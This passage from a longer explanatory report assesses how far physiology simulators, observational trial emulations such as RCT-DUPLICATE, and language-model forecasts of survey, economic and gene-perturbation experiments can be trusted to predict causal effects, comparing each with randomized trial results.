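The study also shows how a direct comparison with the records can mislead. In two situations, the team compared Pulse's average bicarbonate level with the average among patients who got the treatment. Pulse failed the test in the situation where the two averages were closer. The larger gap could have come from unmeasured differences between the patients who got the treatment and those who didn't, but the smaller gap was too big to explain that way. For glucose, the simulated and real values looked almost equally well matched on a chart in two situations, but Pulse failed in only one.

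### Checking how the simulator behaves

Pulse's maintainers say on their website that they haven't done a formal sensitivity analysis, a study of how strongly each input affects each output. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues did one for patients on a ventilator in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse Physiology Engine* (October 2026). They varied seven inputs, including heart rate, blood pressure and the oxygen setting, for a male and a female body with healthy lungs or one of three degrees of lung injury. Typically, three of the seven inputs accounted for 93% of an output's total sensitivity. A user can see from these results which inputs she most needs to measure accurately.

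They also flagged possible problems in the 1,280 runs. Pulse accepted every setting, but its solver failed in 20 runs. In 126 runs some output settled at an implausible value, and in 530 at least one output had not settled by their test. A run could have several flags, and 663 runs (51.8%) had none.

The other half weren't necessarily useless, because one rule flagged any output stuck at its limit, and blood oxygen in a healthy person can properly stay near 100%. In 88.6% of all runs, the solver worked and no output had an implausible value, though some of these runs hadn't settled. Other problems were real, including the 20 solver failures, which all involved the male body and disappeared when the team gave it less blood. In three longer follow-up runs, the oxygen pressure in the arteries settled above 1,400 mmHg, almost twice the total atmospheric pressure at sea level.

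Nanini and colleagues say this kind of screening isn't validation, because they made no comparison with real patients. A run can be stable and plausible and still show the wrong result when a doctor raises the oxygen. The screening also missed most of the faults that the sepsis study found, because it didn't cover blood chemistry or skin temperature. Only 3 of the 85 failures involve the four measurements that both studies fully assessed.

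### Laudy's five levels

In April 2026, Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, proposed a more ambitious scheme, meant to show when a simulation of both of a person's potential outcomes deserves trust. It has five levels:

- **Level 0** compares the simulated outcomes under treatment with those of the people who were really treated, and does the same for the untreated.
- **Level 1** repeats this within groups of similar people.
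- **Level 2** compares the simulated and real outcomes of each individual.
- **Level 3** compares the predicted average effect with the result of a randomized trial or a good natural experiment.
- **Level 4** varies the assumptions that no data can check, to find out how much the conclusions depend on them.

Levels 0 to 2 can check predictions only for the treatment a patient actually got. To draw conclusions about the other treatment, Laudy assumes "transportability across arms", meaning that a simulator accurate for one treatment will be about as accurate for the other. He warns that this assumption can fail without any sign, and suggests measuring accuracy separately for treated and untreated people to look for problems.

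That check can miss confounding. Suppose hospital A hasn't recorded how ill its patients were, and tests two twins. The first reproduces the death rates in the records, 33% on the drug and 18% without it. It passes Level 0 for both groups, and Levels 1 and 2 can't reveal the problem if nothing in the records reflects severity. Yet it predicts that the drug will raise the death rate, when the drug actually lowers it. The second twin correctly predicts a death rate of 22.5% if everyone gets the drug and 30% if no one does. It fails Level 0 because the patients who got the drug were sicker than average. Laudy claims that his method can estimate an average effect without assuming that confounding is absent, but treating these comparisons as a test of the twin requires that assumption.

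Level 3 would reveal the error, because a trial would show the drug lowering the death rate by 7.5 points, whereas the first twin predicts a 15-point rise. Level 3 is the most valuable part of the scheme, but it needs an experiment on the treatment, or at least a good natural experiment. If a large trial in the right patients already exists, a twin adds little to what the hospital knows about the average effect.

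Laudy makes a stronger case that even Level 3 leaves open what share of people benefit from a treatment. He imagines a treatment that raises the average score on some scale from 5 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2 both with and without it. In one simulator, people who do well with the treatment would mostly have done well without it, and 87% of people benefit. In another, those who do well with it would tend to have done badly without it, and only 61% benefit. Both simulators would get the same results at Levels 0 to 3.

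The share who benefit could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%, a wider range than the 60% to 100% he gives. The two distributions of scores overlap by about 80%, so 80% of people could score the same either way while the other 20% gain about 5 points each, which gives the same average. An interventionally correct twin can also get this share wrong, because the definition doesn't cover how one person's outcomes under the two options are related.

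Laudy hopes to use the scheme for simulators built on language models, but he writes that none has yet been through the full set of checks for a specific causal question.

### When conditions change

All the comparisons with real patients use past data. Cornish and colleagues note that they assume patients will respond to treatment after the twin goes into use as they did in the test data. The sepsis patients in their study were in hospital between 2001 and 2012. If doctors now start antibiotics sooner, the same dose of fluids might be followed by different blood pressures, and a twin that was correct for those patients could be wrong for today's. This problem is separate from confounding, so a randomized trial from 2005 would have it too.

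The simulator also changes. Nanini and colleagues tested version 4.3.1 of Pulse, but before they published, its developers released version 4.4.0 with revised models of physiology. The revision may have fixed some of the faults in the atlas or introduced new ones, and the tests would have to be rerun to find out.

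## How often do estimates from observational data match trials?

One way to measure the error in observational estimates is to compare them with the results of randomized experiments on the same questions. In two early comparisons of this kind, the estimates matched the experimental results poorly.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde studied a programme that had randomly assigned disadvantaged Americans either to subsidized work and training or to a control group. Among men, the experiment showed that the programme raised yearly earnings by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys. Compared with men from one survey, the programme seemed to lower yearly earnings by more than $15,000, because the surveyed men had been much better off to begin with. Standard statistical corrections narrowed the gap, but the corrected estimates still differed by thousands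 of dollars, and researchers couldn't reliably identify the right one with the usual tests.

In the 1990s, large observational studies found that women who took hormone therapy after menopause had roughly 40% less heart disease than women who didn't. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, found that oestrogen plus progestin raised the rate of heart disease by about 29%. Confounding explains part of the difference, since the women who chose hormones tended to be healthier. But Hernán and colleagues showed in 2008 that timing also mattered. The extra risk was greatest soon after a woman started, and the observational studies had mostly compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, so they missed many of the early heart attacks. When the team reanalysed one of those studies as if it were a trial, following women from the day they started, hormones seemed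 to raise the risk by 42% in the first two years, though the estimate was imprecise.

### Copying a trial's protocol

Researchers now call this approach trial emulation. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The analyst first writes the protocol of the trial she would run if she could, including who may enter, which treatments it compares and how it assigns them, when follow-up begins and ends, which outcome it measures, and how she will calculate the effect. She then applies that protocol to existing data as closely as the records allow.

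The start of follow-up, or time zero, is easy to get wrong. In a trial, patients qualify, are assigned a treatment and enter follow-up at the same moment. Suppose an analyst starts follow-up at diagnosis and counts as treated anyone who gets a drug within six months. A patient who dies in the second month without the drug counts as untreated, while everyone in the treated group lived long enough to get it. Even a useless drug will then appear to save lives. Huang and colleagues found this error, called immortal time bias, in 30 of 54 published trial emulations of cancer treatments, even though emulation is meant to prevent it.

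The best-known test of the approach is RCT-DUPLICATE, a Harvard project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to emulate 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team chose trials whose patients, drugs and outcomes it could identify in claims. It checked that there were enough patients, and publicly registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

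Each emulation followed people who had just started one of two drugs. The team matched them on a propensity score, the estimated probability of getting one drug rather than the other, given more than 100 recorded characteristics. Ten of the trials had a placebo group. Insurers don't pay for placebos, so in place of that group the team used patients starting another drug that it expected not to affect the outcome.

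In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo (the hazard ratio). In the claims data, the hazard ratio was 0.57 before matching, which greatly overstated the drug's benefit, and 0.82 after matching.

### What counts as a match

Whether 0.82 matches 0.87 depends on the measure. The team used three main tests:

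- **Statistical significance:** both studies find a significant effect in the same direction, or neither finds one. The team gave partial credit if a trial had only set out to show that a drug was no worse than another, and the emulation met that standard but also suggested it was better.
- **Estimate:** the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
- **Standardized difference:** the two estimates differ by less than 1.96 standard errors.

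The third test uses

z = (θ_trial − θ_emulation) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_emulation),

where θ is the logarithm of the hazard ratio and SE its standard error. For LEADER, the logarithms differ by 0.059 and the combined standard error is 0.065, so z is 0.9 and the emulation passes.

The last two tests are easier to pass when the trial is imprecise. PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs that ended early, had a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79. An emulation could have passed the estimate test whether it found that one drug cut heart problems by 40% or that it more than doubled them.

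Across the 32 trials, 75% of emulations met the criterion for significance (56% fully and 19% partially), 66% met the one for the estimate, and 75% met the one for the standardized difference. The correlation between the trial and emulation results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation depends heavily on one trial, RECORD1, which tested a drug to prevent blood clots after hip replacement. The trial found a hazard ratio of 0.25, a much larger effect than in any other pair, and its emulation found 0.17. Without RECORD1, the published estimates give a correlation of about 0.53. Wang and Schneeweiss report that removing one or two outliers could produce a correlation anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

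### Why some emulations failed

In one pair, the trial and the emulation found significant effects in opposite directions. IMPACT tested a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease and found a ratio of 0.85 for flare-ups, against 1.13 in the emulation. Patients had to give up their existing inhalers to enter the trial, and 38% had already been on three drugs. Those among them who were assigned to a two-drug inhaler therefore lost a medicine that may have been helping them. Doctors seldom withdraw a medicine this way in ordinary practice, so the two studies partly measured different effects.

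Confounding more likely explains the mismatch with SAVOR-TIMI, a trial that found a new diabetes drug had no effect on heart problems (hazard ratio 1.00). The emulation found a 19% reduction. It replaced the placebo group with patients on a cheap, older class of drugs, and people who get expensive new drugs tend to be better off in ways that insurance claims don't record.

The team also ran the kind of check that Grünbaum and colleagues propose, testing whether each emulation could reproduce a known effect. Of 35 such checks, 83% came out as expected. But the checks were poor at identifying the emulations that would disagree with their trials. Six of the pairs with a pooled result exceeded the standardized-difference limit, and five of those six had passed their check. In those five cases, an analyst who had no trial to compare against and wanted to know what one would find would have been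 wrongly reassured.

### Judging closeness afterwards

Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the trials into 16 that they had been able to copy closely and 16 that they hadn't. Agreement was much better in the first group. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.53 in the second group, and 88% passed on the standardized difference, compared with 69%. An analyst would know when to trust her answer if she could tell in advance which group her question belonged to.

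However, the team defined "close" after seeing the results. People who already know which emulations failed can easily settle on features that the failures happen to share, which makes the split look more useful than it is. One criterion was whether the drug's effect was delayed, which the team judged from the trial's published graphs, and those graphs don't exist for a trial that hasn't been run. The close group also includes RECORD1, and without it the group's correlation drops from 0.93 to about 0.68.

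Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, examined 29 of the pairs using a measure of disagreement that equals 1 when chance alone can explain the differences. The measure was 1.90 at first, and accounting for how closely each study emulated its trial lowered it only to 1.72. Accounting for three features lowered it to 1.003: treatment that began in hospital (where claims don't record drugs), a requirement to stop existing medicines on entry, and a delayed effect. But they picked these three from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, so the fit may be partly luck.

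### A hundred and six comparisons

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) is a meta-analysis of 106 pairs of observational and trial estimates from 49 studies, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met the RCT-DUPLICATE criteria for closeness. The estimates agreed by the standardized difference test in 79% of all pairs and 87% of the close ones.

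This is better evidence that closeness matters, because the reviewers took their criteria from earlier work instead of writing their own. It isn't fully independent, since 29 of the 106 pairs come from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. The reviewers also looked for design features that could explain the disagreements, and their final model accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Some of the rest is chance, but the three features that explained the disagreements so well in 29 pairs don't explain all of them in the larger set.

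On average, the emulations were hardly biased. Dividing each emulation's ratio by its trial's gives a pooled ratio of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03). But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so this figure doesn't show how far off a single estimate may be, which matters to someone deciding about one drug. Only 59% of the emulations came within 20% of their trial's ratio.

Some kinds of question also had errors that leaned one way:

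| Type of pair | Number | Emulation's ratio divided by trial's |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in veins | 9 | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) |
| Major heart problems | 29 | 0.91 (0.85–0.98) |
| Respiratory outcomes | 5 | 1.20 (1.03–1.40) |
| Any outcome, insurance claims only | 50 | 0.89 (0.81–0.98) |

Where the figures are below 1, the emulations made the drugs look better than the trials did, because a lower ratio means fewer bad outcomes. The reviewers nevertheless describe these figures as underestimates of the treatment effect. The respiratory figure is based on very few trials, apparently the five asthma and lung-disease trials in RCT-DUPLICATE, including IMPACT.

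Nearly all the analysts could also have looked up the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. An analyst may be more likely to look for mistakes when the first result disagrees with a famous trial. The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those studies overstated the treatments' effects on mortality by a ratio of 1.31. They weren't explicit emulations, so the overstatement may be due as much to poor design as to the lack of a known trial result.

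### Forecasting trials before they finish

A fairer test is to emulate a trial that is still running. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this for seven trials, and Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, gave the results in April 2026. Six of the trials had reported by then:

| Trial | Comparison | Forecast | Trial's result | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
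| CAROLINA | Two diabetes drugs, heart problems | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.7 |
| PRONOUNCE | Two prostate cancer drugs, heart problems | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | −0.1 |
| SOUL | Semaglutide tablets or placebo, heart problems | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 0.1 |
| SEPRA | Semaglutide or usual care, blood sugar | 1.30 (1.16–1.44) | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | −0.8 |
| GRADE | Diabetes drugs, blood sugar | 1.01 (0.87–1.17) | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | −2.6 |
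| COBRRA-VTE | Apixaban or rivaroxaban after a clot, bleeding | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | −2.1 |
| COBRRA-AF | The same two drugs for an irregular heartbeat, bleeding | 0.69 (0.66–0.71) | Not yet known | |

Four of the six forecasts fell within the standardized-difference limit. The SOUL forecast is the most impressive, because the trial was precise and found a real benefit, and the unadjusted figure in the claims data was 0.54. The PRONOUNCE forecast is weak evidence, because almost any forecast would have passed.

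Of the two misses, the one on GRADE would have mattered more. The forecast showed no difference where the trial found a clear one. The team attributes this to how clinics measure blood sugar and adjust doses, and had not classed GRADE as a close emulation. It had classed COBRRA-VTE as close, but that forecast missed too. *Bleeding Risk with Apixaban vs. Rivaroxaban in Acute Venous Thromboembolism*, the report of that trial, covers 2,760 patients treated for three months. The forecast correctly identified which drug causes less bleeding but understated its advantage, so a doctor relying on it would still have chosen the right drug. The miss was also narrow. The 0.44 is an odds ratio, and using the trial's risk ratio of 0.46 instead would give a standardized difference of about −1.99, almost exactly at the limit.

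COBRRA-AF hasn't reported results yet. DataLookout's *COmparison of Bleeding Risk Between Rivaroxaban and Apixaban*, a copy of the trial's registry entry updated in October 2026, lists it as still recruiting, with completion expected in December 2027. The trial began in 2021, and its organizers have twice postponed its completion by a year. The forecast is already public, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

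Six results are too few to establish a success rate. If the true rate were 40%, four or more of six forecasts would still succeed about 18% of the time. The forecasts also covered drugs already in wide use, because an emulation requires data from patients who have taken them. AI forecasts of drug trials don't have this restriction.

### A cancer drug that seemed not to work

In the KEYNOTE-189 trial, adding the immunotherapy pembrolizumab to chemotherapy roughly halved the death rate in patients with advanced lung cancer, with a hazard ratio of 0.49. *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* (Merola, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) emulated the trial using the electronic records of 1,854 patients from 52 American health systems and found a hazard ratio of 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.16. The two results are about four standard errors apart.

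| Alive after 12 months | Pembrolizumab and chemotherapy | Chemotherapy only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 69% | 49% |
| Health records | 60% | 58% |

Patients in the records did worse on pembrolizumab than patients in the trial did, and better without it. Merola and colleagues suggest several reasons, including confounding by indication, inaccurate diagnoses in the records, and patients switching treatments, but they can't say how much each contributed. Without the trial, a health system relying on this analysis might have concluded that the drug was hardly worth giving.

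Cancer trials are especially hard to emulate because they select patients by details, such as organ function and tumour type, that ordinary records often lack. Huang and colleagues found that emulations of cancer trials applied only 228 of 568 entry conditions. Of the 21 emulations they could assess, 9 matched the trial on both statistical significance and the estimate, compared with 21 of 32 in RCT-DUPLICATE.

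Better data can bring estimates closer to trial results. *Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials* (2026) used a population-based cancer registry to emulate KEYNOTE-189 and three other trials, and came close to their results. In a 2026 presentation, Wang and Schneeweiss compared several analyses with the lung cancer trial FLAURA, which found a hazard ratio for death of 0.80. An analysis that passed their quality checks gave 0.78, one with too few patients gave 0.97 with a very wide interval, and one affected by immortal time bias gave 2.93. The team runs these checks before comparing outcomes between treatments, so an analyst could use them on a question that no trial has answered.

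### Benchmark, expand, calibrate

An emulation is most useful for questions that finished trials didn't address, such as whether a drug also works in another disease. *A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach* (Wang, Russo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for deciding when to trust an emulation's answer to such a question.

The analyst first emulates a finished trial on a related question. If the true effect in the trial is θ₁, the emulation estimates θ₁ + ξ₁, where ξ₁ is the net divergence due to bias and differences in design. If the match is poor, she stops to work out why. If it is good, she uses the same data and methods on the new question, which gives θ₂ + ξ₂. She then assumes that ξ₂ is about the same as ξ₁ and subtracts it. For example, if the first emulation gave a ratio of 0.80 and the trial found 0.76, the emulation was about 5% too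 high, so she would correct a new estimate of 0.84 to 0.80. She also tries a range of other values for ξ₂ to see how large the divergence would have to be to change her conclusion.

The team tried this on semaglutide, a diabetes drug. SUSTAIN-6 had compared the rate of heart problems on the injected form and on placebo, and PIONEER-6 had tested the tablets. They used SUSTAIN-6 as the benchmark and then treated PIONEER-6 as if its result were unknown. The emulations met the agreement tests before and after calibration.

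The correction was less successful. When the analysts weighted patients by their propensity scores, the divergence in the benchmark was +0.10 standard errors, meaning the emulation slightly understated the drug's benefit. When they matched patients in pairs instead, it was −0.12, a slight overstatement. Correcting for that overstatement made the drug look less effective in PIONEER-6, where the emulation had already understated its benefit. The change of sign suggests that a single benchmark is too noisy to correct a small error, but it doesn't discredit the emulations, because both divergences are tiny and could easily be chance. The calibrated estimates had wide intervals because they allowed for this uncertainty.

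A benchmark may be more useful for identifying which questions to avoid. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* compared semaglutide with an older drug. After benchmarking against the SUSTAIN-6 trial, the analysts changed their protocol to focus on outcomes that didn't include death from any cause. They kept death in their analysis of tirzepatide because the benchmark there had matched the trial on mortality too.

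Issa Dahabreh, James Robins and Miguel Hernán described the difficulties with benchmarking in the journal *Epidemiology* in 2020. A trial and its emulation can give different results because their patients, treatments or follow-up differ, even if the emulation isn't confounded. They can also agree because several errors cancelled out, even if it is confounded. Success on one question doesn't guarantee success on the next, where doctors may have different reasons for choosing the drug.

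Wang and Schneeweiss accept much of this. They list cancelling errors among the limitations of their 2023 study, and in their slides they call the step from ξ₁ to ξ₂ an "untestable assumption". They respond that trials disagree with each other too. EINSTEIN-DVT tested a drug in patients with clots in the legs and found a ratio of 0.68, while EINSTEIN-PE tested the same drug in patients with clots in the lungs and found 1.12. The emulations gave 0.75 for the first trial and 0.67 for the second. The second emulation counts as a failure, but the mismatch may be due to chance error in the trial's result.

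They also argue that the assumption is safer when the new question is close to the old one. Going from hip replacement to knee replacement with the same two drugs is a small step compared with moving to patients who have already had a clot and using a different comparison drug. This seems right, and it gives analysts a reason to look for the nearest trial before relying on an emulation. Few have done so in cancer research. Huang and colleagues found 32 emulations there of treatments that no trial had tested, and none had first been benchmarked against an existing trial.

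## How well do AI models predict experiments not yet run?

Unlike a trial emulation, an AI model can make a forecast from a written description alone, so it can predict the effect of a message nobody has sent or a drug that only trial volunteers have taken. Researchers test these forecasts against experiments whose results the model hasn't seen. They have done this for more than a thousand effects on people's behaviour and for hundreds of changes to living cells, but one widely reported record for drug trials consists of six forecasts.

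### Which message works better?

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments, all run on nationally representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, researchers had shown different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asked everyone the same questions. The team described a hypothetical respondent to GPT-4, gave it one of the messages and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents and took the difference between the average answers to two messages as the predicted effect.

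The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. Some published results may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation was no lower (0.90) for experiments that were still unpublished when that data ended. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on it that averaging GPT-4's forecasts with those of human forecasters gave better predictions than either did alone.

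*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), which summarizes the published version, reports that the forecasts were less accurate for megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments for the same purpose. This is probably because it is easier to tell which of two topics moves people more than to choose between twenty similar appeals to get vaccinated. GPT-4 also predicted effects that were too large, around twice the real ones according to Bickley.

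### How large is the effect?

The correlation between predicted and actual effects doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, and the message with the highest prediction is the best one. But a charity that needs a gain of 5 points to justify its campaign would run it because of the predicted 6, and gain only 3. A model that doubles every effect has the same squared error as one that always predicts zero, because both miss each effect by its full size.

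Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether newer models predict the size of effects accurately. She gave six models the registered plans for 36 studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked them to predict each effect as a number. The studies' results came out in 2026, after each model's stated knowledge cutoff, and the models couldn't search the web.

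Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. If half of the people in a study have a job, for example, 1 SD of employment is 50 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tested, had a median error of 0.053 SD over 862 forecasts, which would be less than 3 percentage points of employment in that example. The mean error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 SD, because some forecasts missed badly. She found that a few papers accounted for much of the total error.

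These errors are small partly because the effects are small, so she also compared the models with two simple baselines. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average effect in all the other papers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
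| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The last column allows for chance error in the experiments' own results, which even a perfect forecaster could not predict. It covers 19 of the 21 papers in the first column. By this measure, Astra's squared error was about 60% lower than that of always predicting zero. Taking square roots gives a typical effect of 0.20 SD and a typical error of 0.12 SD. This accuracy is useful to a government choosing between a dozen programmes, but it leaves real doubt about whether any one of them is worth its cost.

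The doubling of effects seen in GPT-4's predictions seems to have mostly gone, though the two studies cover different kinds of experiment. A line fitted through Astra's forecasts and the results has a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the forecasts had the right scale. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a policymaker can use the width of the range to judge roughly how far to rely on a forecast.

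Some results might still have entered a model's training data before publication, through a conference abstract for instance. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and removed the affected papers. She also asked the models to recall any results. They recalled none from the papers she kept but some from papers she had excluded, which suggests that the question can reveal remembered results. When she removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to half of the total, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

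The sample is less representative than its size suggests. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 passed the checks. Most of the others were dropped because the papers didn't report a matching result or reported something slightly different. The forecasts therefore cover effects that researchers described clearly in advance and then chose to publish. Forecasts also tended to be better when the plans were longer, so the effects of a vague proposal from a ministry might be harder to predict.

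### Realistic answers with wrong effects

Companies and campaigns often use a language model to simulate a crowd of respondents. They check that the simulated answers look like those of real people, then test messages on the crowd. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examines whether passing that check helps show that the simulation can predict a message's effect.

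A model can predict people's answers closely and still get the effect of an action wrong. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 60 to 62 on a 100-point scale. A model that predicts 61 without the message and 60 with it is within two points of both averages, but someone relying on it would conclude that the message lowers support. A model that predicts 50 and 52 gets the effect right, even though both predictions are ten points too low.

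Li and Ji simulated the answers of 59,508 people from 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 ways of communicating about climate change. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all well behind the best models of 2026. The simulated answers differed from people's actual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, about as much as the predictions of two simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the average effects were off by around 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

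They then chose a prompt the way a company without experimental results would have to, by picking the one that produced the most realistic answers for the group that had received no message. That prompt, which included examples from similar respondents, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases, and in one case the error rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from people's values to their actions, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but it didn't consistently do better on the realism check.

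Predictions of what people would do were worse than predictions of what they would believe. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with taking the action in the experiment. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, so the model overstated the link between belief and action. Stronger models may overstate it less, but a user can't tell by checking whether their answers look realistic.

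### Can a model stand in for one person?

Some researchers build "digital twins" of survey respondents by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. Unlike an engineer's digital twin of a wing, these twins contain no equations. Early results looked impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins based on interviews that scored 0.83 on a standard social survey, where 1 means the twins match people's answers as well as people match their own when asked again. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

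*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions, and the twins mainly used GPT-4.1. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predicted which people would answer higher than others.

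| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. Five hundred answers made the predictions barely more accurate than age, income, politics and other basic facts did, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The twins' average answer to a question missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help.

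The twins also did suspiciously well on famous experiments. People tend to stick with the default option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new version of it. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known one. Testing a model on textbook findings can therefore make it look much better than it would be on a new question.

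Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why high accuracy is weak evidence that a model can predict how individuals differ. Almost everyone prefers a pay rise to a parking fine, so a forecaster who gives the average answer to each question will be close for most people without knowing anything about them. Ahn and colleagues made that forecast in four datasets, and it was more accurate than the language models' predictions in all four. Once they subtracted the average answer to each question, the models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the remaining differences between people.

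No model could predict the inconsistency in people's answers. But when the same participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, around 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, a person might be cautious in general but happy to gamble on shares. The model predicted about a tenth of this question-specific variation, whereas people's own earlier answers predicted 58%. Further training on human answers made two models worse at predicting this variation.

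Comparing a model's predictions with the average answer is unfair in one respect, because a forecaster can calculate the average only after other people have answered the question. For a question nobody has asked, the model's guess at the average may be the best available. In the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, these guesses correlated at 0.77 with the real averages. A twin is therefore useful for roughly estimating average opinion, but a poor substitute for asking a particular customer or patient.

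Good twins would also need to respond correctly to an intervention. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and people's full profiles to predict the results of two experiments on opt-in and opt-out choices, one about organ donation and one about green energy. The average effects calculated from the twins were substantially biased.

### Switching genes on and off

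Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that haven't been run.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods in *Nature Methods* in 2025. One of their datasets came from an experiment that had boosted 100 genes in leukaemia cells one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other half.

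The baseline for pairs of genes adds their separate effects. If boosting gene A raises the activity of some third gene by 2 units (on a logarithmic scale) and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that boosting both will raise it by 3. It doesn't use the training data on pairs. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. For genes missing from the training data altogether, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or a prediction equal to the average of the changes seen in training.

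Adding up the effects of single genes can't reveal the pairs biologists most want to find, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone. The deep models, which should have an advantage here, were no better at finding such pairs than a forecast that boosting genes changes nothing.

Henry Miller and colleagues objected later in 2025 that the usual error measures are at fault. Most genes hardly respond to any given change, so a model can score well on an average over thousands of genes by predicting little change, and the average may hide a model's success on the few that do respond. Using measures designed to avoid this, they found that deep models did beat uninformative baselines. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models had learned nothing, but beating those baselines isn't enough for a laboratory deciding whether to skip an experiment, which needs a model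 that beats the best simple method on the outcome it cares about.

The Virtual Cell Challenge, the Arc Institute's 2025 contest, was well designed to settle such disputes. The institute silenced 300 genes in human stem cells, released the results for half of them, and asked entrants to predict the effects of silencing others, including 100 that it held back for the final ranking. One of the three scores measured whether a prediction was closer to the results of the matching experiment than to those of other experiments. Entrants could raise that score by exaggerating the changes they predicted, without making their predictions more accurate, so a high ranking was weak evidence that a model could replace an experiment.

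Larger models have been released since the 2025 comparisons, so those results don't settle how good the best models are now. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes efforts at Biohub, the research organization backed by Mark Zuckerberg, and at the company GenBio. In the near term, they aim to build a model that predicts how a series of interventions would affect a cell. Drug companies would use it to discard weak ideas before spending years on them. To establish that such a model outperforms the older ones, its makers would have to show that it beats the adding baseline on pairs it hasn't seen.

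### Five out of six drug trials

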